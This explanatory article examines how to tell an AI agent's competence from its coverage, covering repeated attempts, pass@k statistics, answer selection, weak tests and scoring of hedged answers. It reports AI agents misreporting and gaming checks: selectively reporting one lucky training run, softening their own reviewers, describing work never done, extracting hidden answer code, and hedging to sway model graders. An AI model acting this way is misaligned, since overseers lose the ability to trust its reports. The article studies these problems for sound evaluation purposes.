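# Hedged answers, many attempts and selective credit: telling an AI agent's competence from its coverage

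## What an agent does on a long task and what its overseer sees

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running code and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can take a request such as "fix this bug" or "find a faster way to run this analysis" and work on it for minutes or days before returning anything. Its overseer is the person, organisation or automated checker that must then decide how far to trust the work.

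An agent with enough time and computing power can make success likely without being very skilled. It can give several answers, write a plan for every possible outcome, or repeat an attempt until one succeeds. The agent's coverage is the chance that at least one of its answers or attempts is right. Its competence is its ability to reliably produce the right answer, or pick it out from several, without anyone identifying it afterwards. An overseer who sees only a success can easily mistake coverage for competence, and will expect too much of the agent next time.

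### How a run unfolds

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last message. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a loop with inputs and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, any standing instructions from the model's developer, and the set-up of the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. At each step the model writes a message, often after some reasoning, that revises its plan, calls a tool or drafts an answer. The tool might be a web search, a file editor or a program that runs code. The tool's result, including any error messages, goes back to the model, which then takes another step. The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

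Failure is an ordinary part of a long task. For example, an agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages when several fail, and edits the file again. On a larger job, it can also start subagents, which are agents that each do part of the work in their own loop and return their results.

Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night of such work on an iPhone app. One agent acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, it started a new agent, which wrote a plan for the manager to approve. The new agent then built the feature and added tests and a screen recording as proof. Two other models reviewed the change, the building agent fixed the problems they found, and the manager merged it and started the next feature. The agents finished 11 features in 14.6 hours.

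Most uses are far shorter. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. But people have been giving agents bigger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some agents run indefinitely across many sessions, and Anthropic's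 *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to them.

### What the overseer can check

A run produces a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It usually ends with a final report, the agent's account of its work, which is often all the overseer reads. Both differ from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

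Overseers have practical reasons for reading only the final report. Blahunka's single night produced transcripts of 11 building agents, 22 reviews and the manager's own session. To find out where the time had gone, Blahunka gave them all to another agent, which expected to put about 10% of that time in the wrong category. According to Johnston and colleagues, more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Approving each step also gets harder as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of newcomers, although they also interrupted it more often.

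So the overseer relies on checks of the finished work. If a question has one right answer, a program can compare the agent's answer with an answer key. For software, the program runs tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the software behaves as it should. Anthropic rates checks of this kind as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. For example, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Tests can also be too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems.

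When no program can check an agent's work, a second language model can judge it. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 scientific papers each, every one a follow-up to a recent paper by someone else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of those papers, describes how they were graded. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, applied a tree of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the values in the paper trace back to recorded outputs. It marked each criterion as pass, fail or undetermined, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence. It graded every paper four times, and the benchmark combined the four verdicts into one. Repeated grading matters because a model judge can reach different verdicts on the same work.

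A model judge can also be persuaded. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. In that researcher's experience, agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had accomplished something when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These are impressions from unusually demanding use, and newer models have since replaced both models. But they show why an overseer might still want a human expert to read the work. Developers calibrate model judges against experts, but experts are slow and expensive.

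### Training on final results

Checks like these also shape an agent before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The score often depends only on the final result. If two of eight attempts at a coding problem pass the tests, training makes every step of those two attempts somewhat more likely, including good ideas, pointless detours and lucky guesses. Over many thousands of problems, training's effect on the pointless steps tends to cancel out because they appear in failures about as often as in successes, but any habit that raises the score survives.

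Such habits include trying many things, if the grader looks only at the final result, and describing the work flatteringly, if the grader is a judge that reads the description.

Reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to score reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. A researcher at Redwood Research suspects that poor grading on these harder-to-verify tasks is the main reason agents oversell their work. On this view, training rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would show and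 for not saying they had skipped them. This is a tentative guess based on how the models behave.

### Forty training runs

Suppose a company trains small language models by a standard method, and the models score about 60 out of 100 on a test. Repeating the same method typically moves the score about two points up or down, because each training run starts from different random numbers and takes the data in a different random order. The company asks an agent to find a better method.

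The agent trains a model with a small change to the procedure, not knowing that the change has no effect, and gets a score of 59. It adjusts a setting that makes no difference, trains again and gets 61. It carries on in this way through forty near-identical training runs, each of them one attempt within the agent's single long run. Most of the scores fall between 58 and 62, but one is 64 by luck.

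The agent then describes the change in its final report, gives a plausible reason why it should help, and states that the new method raises the score from 60 to 64. It does not mention the other thirty-nine attempts. Anyone who repeats the test on that model will get 64 again, but the next model the company trains with the new method will most likely score about 60. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar case from a real experiment, in which two leading models repeated near-identical training runs and barely mentioned it, if at all.

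The agent in the example made many attempts, saw how they turned out and chose which one to report. It could also have given a hedged answer, which names incompatible possibilities so that some part of it will look right later. For example, if the company had asked at the start what was wrong with the old method, the agent might have replied that the model probably needs to learn in larger steps, although smaller steps could work better. Or the agent might have submitted a contingent plan, which sets out different steps for different results, such as training for longer if the score rises, restoring the old setting if it falls and changing the data if it stays the same. A plan with a branch for every result will include the one that occurs, so the overseer learns little from it about which result the agent expected.

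Trying many things is still often the right way to work. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can try forty repairs, keep the one that passes and end up with a working program. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluation, proposing many solutions is valid where one working solution is enough. A standard measure for such cases is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Listing options can also be polite. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, the most common reason Claude Code stopped of its own accord was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of those stops. Branches in a plan are also sensible when nobody can know beforehand what the work will turn up.

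Even the forty training runs would have been good practice if the agent had reported their average, because the company could have seen from an average of about 60 that the change does nothing. The problem is what the agent claims based on the single 64, or what the overseer infers from it. The overseer can reach a wrong conclusion even if the agent says nothing false.

### From one success to the next task

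The overseer has seen the agent succeed and must judge what that success shows about the next task. If the 64 came from a method that works, the company can use the method on a much larger and more expensive model, and it has some reason to give the agent another research problem. Both decisions are mistakes if the 64 came from luck, and the final report could read the same either way.

Kirgis and colleagues break a company's decision about whether to deploy an agent into inferences: from a test score to a capability, from the capability to usefulness in real work, and from the capability to safe and reliable operation. A pass mark alone is weak evidence for any of them. An agent that fixed a bug may have understood the fault, or it may have copied the repair from the project's history, so they argue for studying the transcripts systematically. An agent that had forty tries and a scoring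 program during testing may also get only one try with a customer, and no program to check whether it worked.

Evaluators of AI capabilities face the same difficulty. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often got its results by breaking the tasks' rules, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, and when it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours with an enormous margin of error. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating is a different fault from luck, but here too the estimate of the model's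 ability depended on how it had succeeded, and METR's choice of how to count the cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

A mistaken inference may spread furthest in research, because other people build on the result. Agents already do a good deal of research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Yet of the 135 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed the check for research integrity, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. None of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished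 papers, whose original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided but could not make substantial progress towards an answer. Most readers of a new finding don't have the agent's complete working files, as the judge in the first study did, and haven't already worked on the question themselves, as the graders in the second had.

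## What one success in many attempts shows

An overseer can learn little from one success without knowing how many attempts there were and who or what selected the successful one. Elementary probability makes both points precise.

"Coverage", in the sense of the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study in which models sampled many solutions to the same problem.

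Competence is the probability that the one answer the agent submits is right. The agent may make many attempts first, as long as it chooses which answer to submit. Coverage can be far higher than competence. It is never lower, because the submitted answer can be right only if at least one attempt was right.

### From one attempt to fifty

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

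pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 64% in 20 and 92% in 50, even though it is no more likely to succeed on its fiftieth attempt than on its first.

A stricter measure is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. The same agent has a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten equally hard requests without a failure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the probability of at least one success as a measure of whether retries can rescue a task, and the probability that every attempt succeeds as a measure of whether success is reproducible.

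Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators run the agent N times, count C successes and estimate. Putting C/N into the formula in place of p gives a value of pass@k that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead works out how often a random choice of k of the N recorded runs would include at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(N − C, k) / choose(N, k)

Here choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Suppose one run in twenty succeeded. A random ten of the twenty will include that run half the time, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%, while the cruder method gives 40%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. The matching estimator for all-k success is choose(C, k) / choose(N, k).

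The estimate can still mislead at the extremes. With no successes it is zero for every k, yet an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails twenty times in a row 36% of the time. If k equals N, the total number of attempts, the estimate is 100% as soon as there is one success. An overseer faces the same problem when an agent reports a success but not the number of attempts. The overseer needs that number to estimate the agent's chance of success per attempt, which would be 2.5% for one success in forty attempts.

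### What an average hides

Evaluations usually report an average over many tasks, and very different agents can have the same average. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models, one that succeeds half the time on every task and one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 50%, but they differ on other measures.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
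|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 97% | 50% |
| Success in all five attempts | 3% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least 20% of the time | 100% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least 80% of the time | 0% | 50% |

The last two rows give values of Cover@tau, a measure that Dragoi and colleagues propose. It is the share of tasks on which the model's probability of success per attempt is at least tau. At a low tau, the share includes tasks the model can do only sometimes, while at a high tau it includes only those the model can do dependably.

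Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau over all values of tau, with weights k(1 − tau)^(k − 1). For k = 1, the weights are equal. For k = 50, 92% of the weight falls on values of tau below 5%. A high pass@50 therefore shows mainly that the model has at least a small chance of solving most of the tasks.

Measuring dependability takes many runs per task. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) took 16 responses to each problem to measure "coverage", their term for what Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@tau. With so few responses, a single right one is enough to clear a 5% threshold, so at that threshold the measure shows only whether the model ever succeeded.

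Training can make a model more dependable without much widening its coverage. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. With twenty attempts per task, however, the two versions succeeded at almost the same rate. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do sometimes.

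Training can even reduce coverage while single attempts improve. Zhou (2026) offers an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. Training scores small groups of attempts, and if a correct approach appears only once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight will not include it 92% of the time. The approach then earns no reward, and it may disappear as training on other problems makes the model's attempts less varied.

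### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

The pass@k formula applies to a single task with one success rate, p. Applying it to the average success rate across tasks overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, its coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. Calculated from its measured success rate on each problem, coverage is only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

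Very hard problems also change the shape of the curve. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, each further attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that probability shrinks exponentially. The average over many problems improves much more slowly, as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examine why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The easy problems drop out after a few attempts, leaving a tail of problems with tiny values of p. They prove that a power law appears if this tail is thick enough.

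For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability that all k attempts fail is exactly 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved, and it takes 99 to reduce that to 1%. If p were instead 50% on every problem, which gives the same average, seven attempts would leave less than 1% unsolved. With a power law, halving the number of unsolved problems requires multiplying the number of attempts, whereas halving the chance of failure on a single problem takes only a fixed number of extra attempts.

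Attempts may also repeat the same mistakes. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that a coding model given eight attempts at a bug looked for the fault in only 1.4 different places on average, and in about 2 after training that encouraged variety. If the fault is somewhere else, most of the attempts are wasted. In the extreme case, where fifty attempts always succeed or fail together, an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has 5% coverage, rather than the 92% it would have if the attempts were independent.

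How much this matters depends on how the agent makes its attempts. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found almost no correlation between separate sessions of one model on the same problem after accounting for the problem's difficulty. Attempts within a single long run have more in common, because the agent reads its own earlier work. It may carry a wrong idea from one attempt to the next, or learn from an error message and do better.

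An agent that never repeats an answer can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. If a question has twenty possible answers, random guessing finds the right one within twenty tries 64% of the time, while trying each answer once always finds it.

Coverage is especially misleading when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, giving both answers guarantees that one is correct. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers took only about 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, a model without special training reached a pass@k of 100%. Random guessing among 30 values would reach 97% coverage after 100 attempts, but its Cover@tau at a threshold of 5% would be zero.

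More attempts at one task also reveal little about how an agent will do on others. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating a model's average accuracy over a set of mathematics problems, ten thousand attempts at each problem are about as useful as two independent ones. An overseer who wants to predict an agent's performance on other tasks should test it on different tasks.

### Who picks the right attempt

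In most uses, somebody has to act on one answer: install one patch, which is a proposed change to the code, or follow one plan. So something has to choose among the attempts, and the result is right only if a right attempt exists and the choice falls on it:

P(success) = P(a right attempt exists) × P(a right one is picked, if one exists)

Iyengar uses this product for models and coding agents, and *TRACE* (2026) uses it for agents that search for information. The first factor is coverage, and the second measures the skill of whoever picks among the attempts. If the picker is the agent, or a program that will also be available on the next job, the product is the competence of the whole system, which consists of the model, the checker and the allowed number of attempts. An examiner who picks using an answer key supplies part of the success.

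Coverage therefore counts as competence only if the system can identify the correct attempt without outside help. An agent that has a 5% chance of success per attempt and can't tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones would have to choose at random. After fifty attempts, its coverage would be 92%, but the answer it submitted would still be right 5% of the time.

Real systems pick among their attempts better than chance but not perfectly. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes an agent that made eight separate attempts at each of 500 software problems. An average attempt solved about 68% of them. The system tested the patches against one another's tests and picked a correct one for 75% of the problems, while perfect selection would have reached 81.6%. Its selection method therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over an average attempt.

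Without a checker, a common way to choose an answer is to take a vote among the attempts. Bay and Yearick analysed a record in which a very small model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. Voting stopped improving after about 64 attempts. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

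Better selection also has a limit, because a selector can only choose from answers the model proposed. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this limit to diagnose a system. If perfect selection would add a lot and the actual selector recovers little of that gain, more attempts are the wrong remedy.

Even within a single run, an agent can produce a correct answer before it identifies that answer as correct. *Termination Lag* (2026) followed coding agents step by step and found that, in successful runs, between a third and more than half of the steps came after the first correct patch. Some of those steps may have been sensible testing, but an agent that is still testing has not yet confirmed that its patch is correct.

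### A proof, a bug fix and a strategy

Formal mathematics comes closest to an ideal checker. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and a small trusted program checks every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures, nearly all from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and the final check ran in a separate environment that they could not tamper with. With one attempt per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models resolved none.

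Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with varying budgets and set-ups, and the number of conjectures it had resolved rose to five. It resolved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. For the last two, a single attempt would probably have failed, but the system still identified which attempt had worked, so its coverage was real competence. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the original test.

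The checker certifies only the proof it has examined. GPT-6 Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none of them. One success in three attempts is also weak evidence about p, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The checker would also accept a correct proof of a formal statement that differs from the question mathematicians had in mind. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 lesser-known conjectures that an AI system had translated into Lean, and considered it likely that at least some of the translations were wrong.

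Software tests are weaker checkers because they try only some of the ways a program might be used. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. Of these, 2,184 failed, about a fifth, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, the repaired program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

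Weak tests put a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose they pass every right patch and also a share f of the wrong ones. If the system picks at random among the patches that pass, the probability that its choice is right cannot exceed:

p / (p + f(1 − p))

For p = 5% and f = 5%, the ceiling is 51%. Fifty attempts still give 92% coverage, but the patch the system submits is right only about half the time, and further attempts will not change this. Iyengar derives a more general form of this ceiling that also allows for tests that reject right answers.

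The problem is worse when the agent cannot fix the bug at all. Each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty attempts passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in experiments. Agents solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes are more likely on the hard tasks that remain. If a false pass has bad consequences, extra attempts soon do more harm than good.

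The problem remains with better models. Across 17 older models, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed a fixed set of tests more often, from 1.5% of the time for the weakest model to 31% for GPT-4o. Tests can also reject correct answers. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined tasks whose tests seemed to demand one particular way of fixing a bug. Most of the failed patches that it regraded passed after the tests were loosened. An overseer using such strict tests may discard a correct answer that the agent found.

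Suppose a company asks an agent how to enter a new market, and won't see the results for a year. The agent writes ten strategies, and there may well be a 90% chance that at least one would work. The company can follow only one, and it has no way to know today which would work. It could ask other models, but they tend to share the same errors. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. On a set of hard science questions, however, asking for nine judgements instead of one helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

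The company could also ask human experts, but their time is limited. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, address this shortage with a system that looks for specific errors in each candidate and then checks whether each error is real. The aim is to discard as many bad candidates as possible while rarely discarding a good one. The same approach could remove a strategy that rests on a miscalculation or overlooks a regulation, but it could not certify that any of the remaining strategies will succeed.

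After a year, one of the ten strategies in the agent's old document may prove to be a good one, but the company will know which only because it has seen what happened in the market. It will not be able to estimate p, because it tried at most one strategy and never saw how the others would have turned out.

### If only the product matters

If a customer can properly check that a program works, it doesn't matter to them whether the agent wrote it on the first attempt or the fiftieth. A proof is likewise no less valid because earlier attempts failed, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom report GPT-6 Astra's extra results.

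But the objection assumes that the product is good, which the checker has to establish. When the tests are weak, a patch that passes after fifty tries at a hard bug deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first try, because the failures suggest that p is low, and a lower p means that a smaller share of passing patches are right. The number of attempts also matters when the agent picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the winning score is probably inflated.

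Some attempts also have effects that an agent cannot undo. It can delete a failed program and start again, but it cannot take back a payment or an email to a customer. For such work, the probability that every attempt succeeds is a better measure than pass@k, which can be high even when most attempts fail.

Finally, someone who buys one product is often deciding whether to order another. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced AI solutions to open problems "a numerator without a denominator" because the announcements leave out how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve. A theorem that a computer has checked is still proved, but without that number nobody can say how likely the same system is to prove another one, or what the attempt would cost.

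## Hedged answers and plans for every case

An agent can also raise its coverage with a single hedged answer, by naming several incompatible possibilities or using wording loose enough to fit several outcomes. A program can run tests on fifty patches to find the ones that pass, but the reader of a hedged answer usually has to work out which possibility is correct.

### Four replies to one question

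Suppose an online shop is losing some of its orders, and its owner asks an agent why. There are four possible causes, and exactly one is real. On the available evidence, the chances are 45% for the payment service, 40% for the database, 10% for the network and 5% for a wrongly set clock.

The agent might reply that the cause is either the payment service or the database, which is a list of incompatible answers. It might reply that orders fail because of the way the shop's components interact under certain conditions. This is too vague to be wrong, since it fits any of the four causes. The agent might instead state its uncertainty honestly, by saying that the payment service is slightly more likely than the database, that neither is certain, and that last night's payment log should help to settle it. Or it might abstain and tell the owner that the records are not good enough for a diagnosis.

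An overseer can judge such replies by what each rules out and whether it helps the owner choose an action. The list rules out the network and the clock, so the owner has two things to check instead of four. The honest statement rules out nothing completely, but it ranks the causes and gives the owner a first step. Abstention rules out nothing either, but the owner knows to collect better records or ask someone else. The vague reply neither rules anything out nor helps the owner choose, and because it looks like a diagnosis, the owner may stop looking for one.

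In its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and to avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" on questions with no reasonable opposing view. Whether an agent follows such rules depends partly on how graders score its answers.

### What a list should earn

The simplest rule gives full credit to any list that contains the true cause, so adding causes to a list always raises its average score. Naming the payment service alone scores 0.45 on average, adding the database raises that to 0.85, and naming all four causes guarantees a perfect score.

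A stricter rule gives a list of k answers only 1/k of a point if it contains the correct one. The expected score is then the average probability of the listed answers. That average cannot exceed the probability of the most likely answer, so naming that answer alone never has a lower expected score than giving a list.

The first rule scores recall alone and the second scores precision, both standard measures from research on search engines. Recall is the share of the right answers that the list includes, and precision is the share of the listed answers that are right. When only one answer is right, a list of k answers that includes it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/k.

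The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For a list of k answers that includes the single right one, F1 is 2/(k + 1). Adding a second answer raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

Teachers have another rule, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied to language models. Test-takers cross out the options they believe are wrong. With n options, each wrong option crossed out earns 1/(n − 1) of a point, and crossing out the right one loses a whole point. The remaining options are in effect a list, and keeping an option gives a better expected score than crossing it out only if its probability is above 1/n. The expected scores for the shop's four causes are as follows.

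| Causes named | Full credit | 1/k credit | F1 | Crossing out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Payment service, database | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Payment service, database, network | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The last two rules favour naming both leading suspects, which makes sense if the owner can easily check both. If the owner has time or money for only one repair, the 1/k rule better reflects the list's value. The right rule therefore depends on the reader, and *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes procedures for finding out how much longer a list a particular user would accept for a better chance that it includes the true answer.

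The 1/k rule also has the known weakness of ignoring risk. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) illustrates this with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or diseased. One guesses at random, and the other always answers "healthy or diseased". Both average half a point per patient, but the second earns exactly that every time, while the first gets either one or zero. A hospital manager who dislikes risk should prefer the second doctor, so the paper values a correct two-item list at between 0.65 and 0.8 of a point instead of 0.5. The F1 value of two thirds falls within that range.

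That correction brings back some of the original problem. The doctor who never diagnoses anyone scores 0.65 per patient, more than a doctor who commits to a diagnosis and is right 60% of the time. The first doctor is honest and avoids harmful mistakes, but the hospital would learn nothing about any patient.

Lists are most informative when an answerer gives them only where they are needed. The same paper tested a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on 40 data sets. The classifier named a single category for 94% of cases and gave a short list for the rest. Those lists averaged 2.3 categories and included the right one 90% of the time. A similar classifier that always had to name one category was right in 83% of the cases where the first classifier named one, but in only 52% of the cases where it gave a list. A list was therefore a warning that a single answer would be unreliable.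 Even so, under the 1/k rule the lists would score at most 0.45 on average, less than the 0.52 for always naming one category.

Ruling out wrong answers also seems to be a somewhat different skill from picking the right one. *Check The Scoreboard* compared 31 models on multiple-choice questions and found that scoring them by elimination changed their ranking more than rewording the usual instructions did. The models also differed in ways that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show. Llama 3.1 models tended not to cross out wrong options, and some weaker models often abstained when they could, while the strongest GPT-5 models rarely did.

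### Research agents that return too much

Many questions have several right answers, such as which countries meet a set of conditions. An agent that searches for them has to decide when its list is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 questions of this general kind, each with a known set of answers, across 17 fields. It describes agents that list many low-confidence answers to raise recall.

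A response is "correct with extraneous answers" if it includes everything in the reference set plus at least one wrong item. One example is answering "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Another is naming both Brazil and Italy as the winner of the 1994 World Cup, where Brazil beat Italy in the final. When a question has one answer, such a response counts as a failure.

Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent gave responses of this kind to 10.3% of questions, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research to 11.7% and Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.9%. Haiku's figure is low because it seldom found every right answer, so it is not evidence of restraint. Among responses that did include every right answer, about 13% of Haiku's and Gemini's also contained wrong ones, compared with 21% of o3 Deep Research's.

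These figures may count mistaken beliefs as well as hedging. An agent that lists Pluto among the planets may believe that Pluto is one. Gupta and colleagues graded only the final lists, so they could not see how confident an agent was in each item, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. The category also leaves out hedged lists that missed one of the right answers. The figures show that agents often return too many items, but the claim that they do so to raise recall is an interpretation.

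An agent can raise its expected F1 score on a list of answers by adding guesses. F1 equals twice the number of right items listed, divided by the length of the list plus the number of right items that exist. If ten items are right and the agent has listed eight of them with no mistakes, its F1 is 16/18, or 89%. Adding a ninth item raises the expected score if that item has more than a 44% chance of being right. In general the threshold is half the current score, so an agent that has done badly gains by adding guesses that a more successful agent should leave out. A model rewarded for finding as many faults as possible in someone else's work has a similar incentive to report too many.

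An all-or-nothing rule removes much of this incentive. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) awards a point only for a complete list with no extras. It is a series of tests by a company that gives developers access to many models. Under this rule, an agent that judges each item separately should include only those more likely right than wrong. With one search provider, Claude Opus 5 scored 35% with a single search turn, 58% with up to five and 77% with up to 25. The additional searching must have helped the model find and filter answers, because padding the list could not have produced this improvement.

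However, the rule gives no credit for a partly useful answer. In one of OpenRouter's examples, the agent had to find the universities that appeared in three rankings. It gave two of the five as the complete answer and put its confidence at 55%. Both names were right, and the modest confidence gave the reader a reason to check further, but the answer scored zero, the same as a list of invented universities would have.

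Newer agents do much better than those in the original study. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) lists a DeepSearchQA score of 94.2% for Anthropic's models of that generation. OpenRouter's scores are lower partly because its agents could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages.

### Whether a hedge fools the grader

An answer that names several possibilities earns credit only if the grader accepts it. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, using language models as graders and giving them the correct answer. They told two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, to include several answers when unsure and to keep the wording vague. Their sample answer for the capital of Spain named Madrid and then mentioned Barcelona. Four models graded the answers, either as right or wrong or on a scale from 0 to 1.

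Hedged answers usually scored lower than plain ones when graders could only mark answers right or wrong. The clearest exception was the smallest grader, Gemma-2-2B, which sometimes marked every answer in a group as correct. When GPT-4.1 mini graded its own answers to difficult science questions, hedging turned a fail into a pass on 3.8% of the conceptual questions and 1.1% of the numerical ones.

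Partial credit made the graders easier to sway. On the 0-to-1 scale, hedging raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on about a third of the same questions, although its average still fell. For Qwen, the weaker of the two models answering, hedging raised the average in seven of eight comparisons on the science questions. The gains were small, but they went to the model whose plain answers would have been wrong more often.

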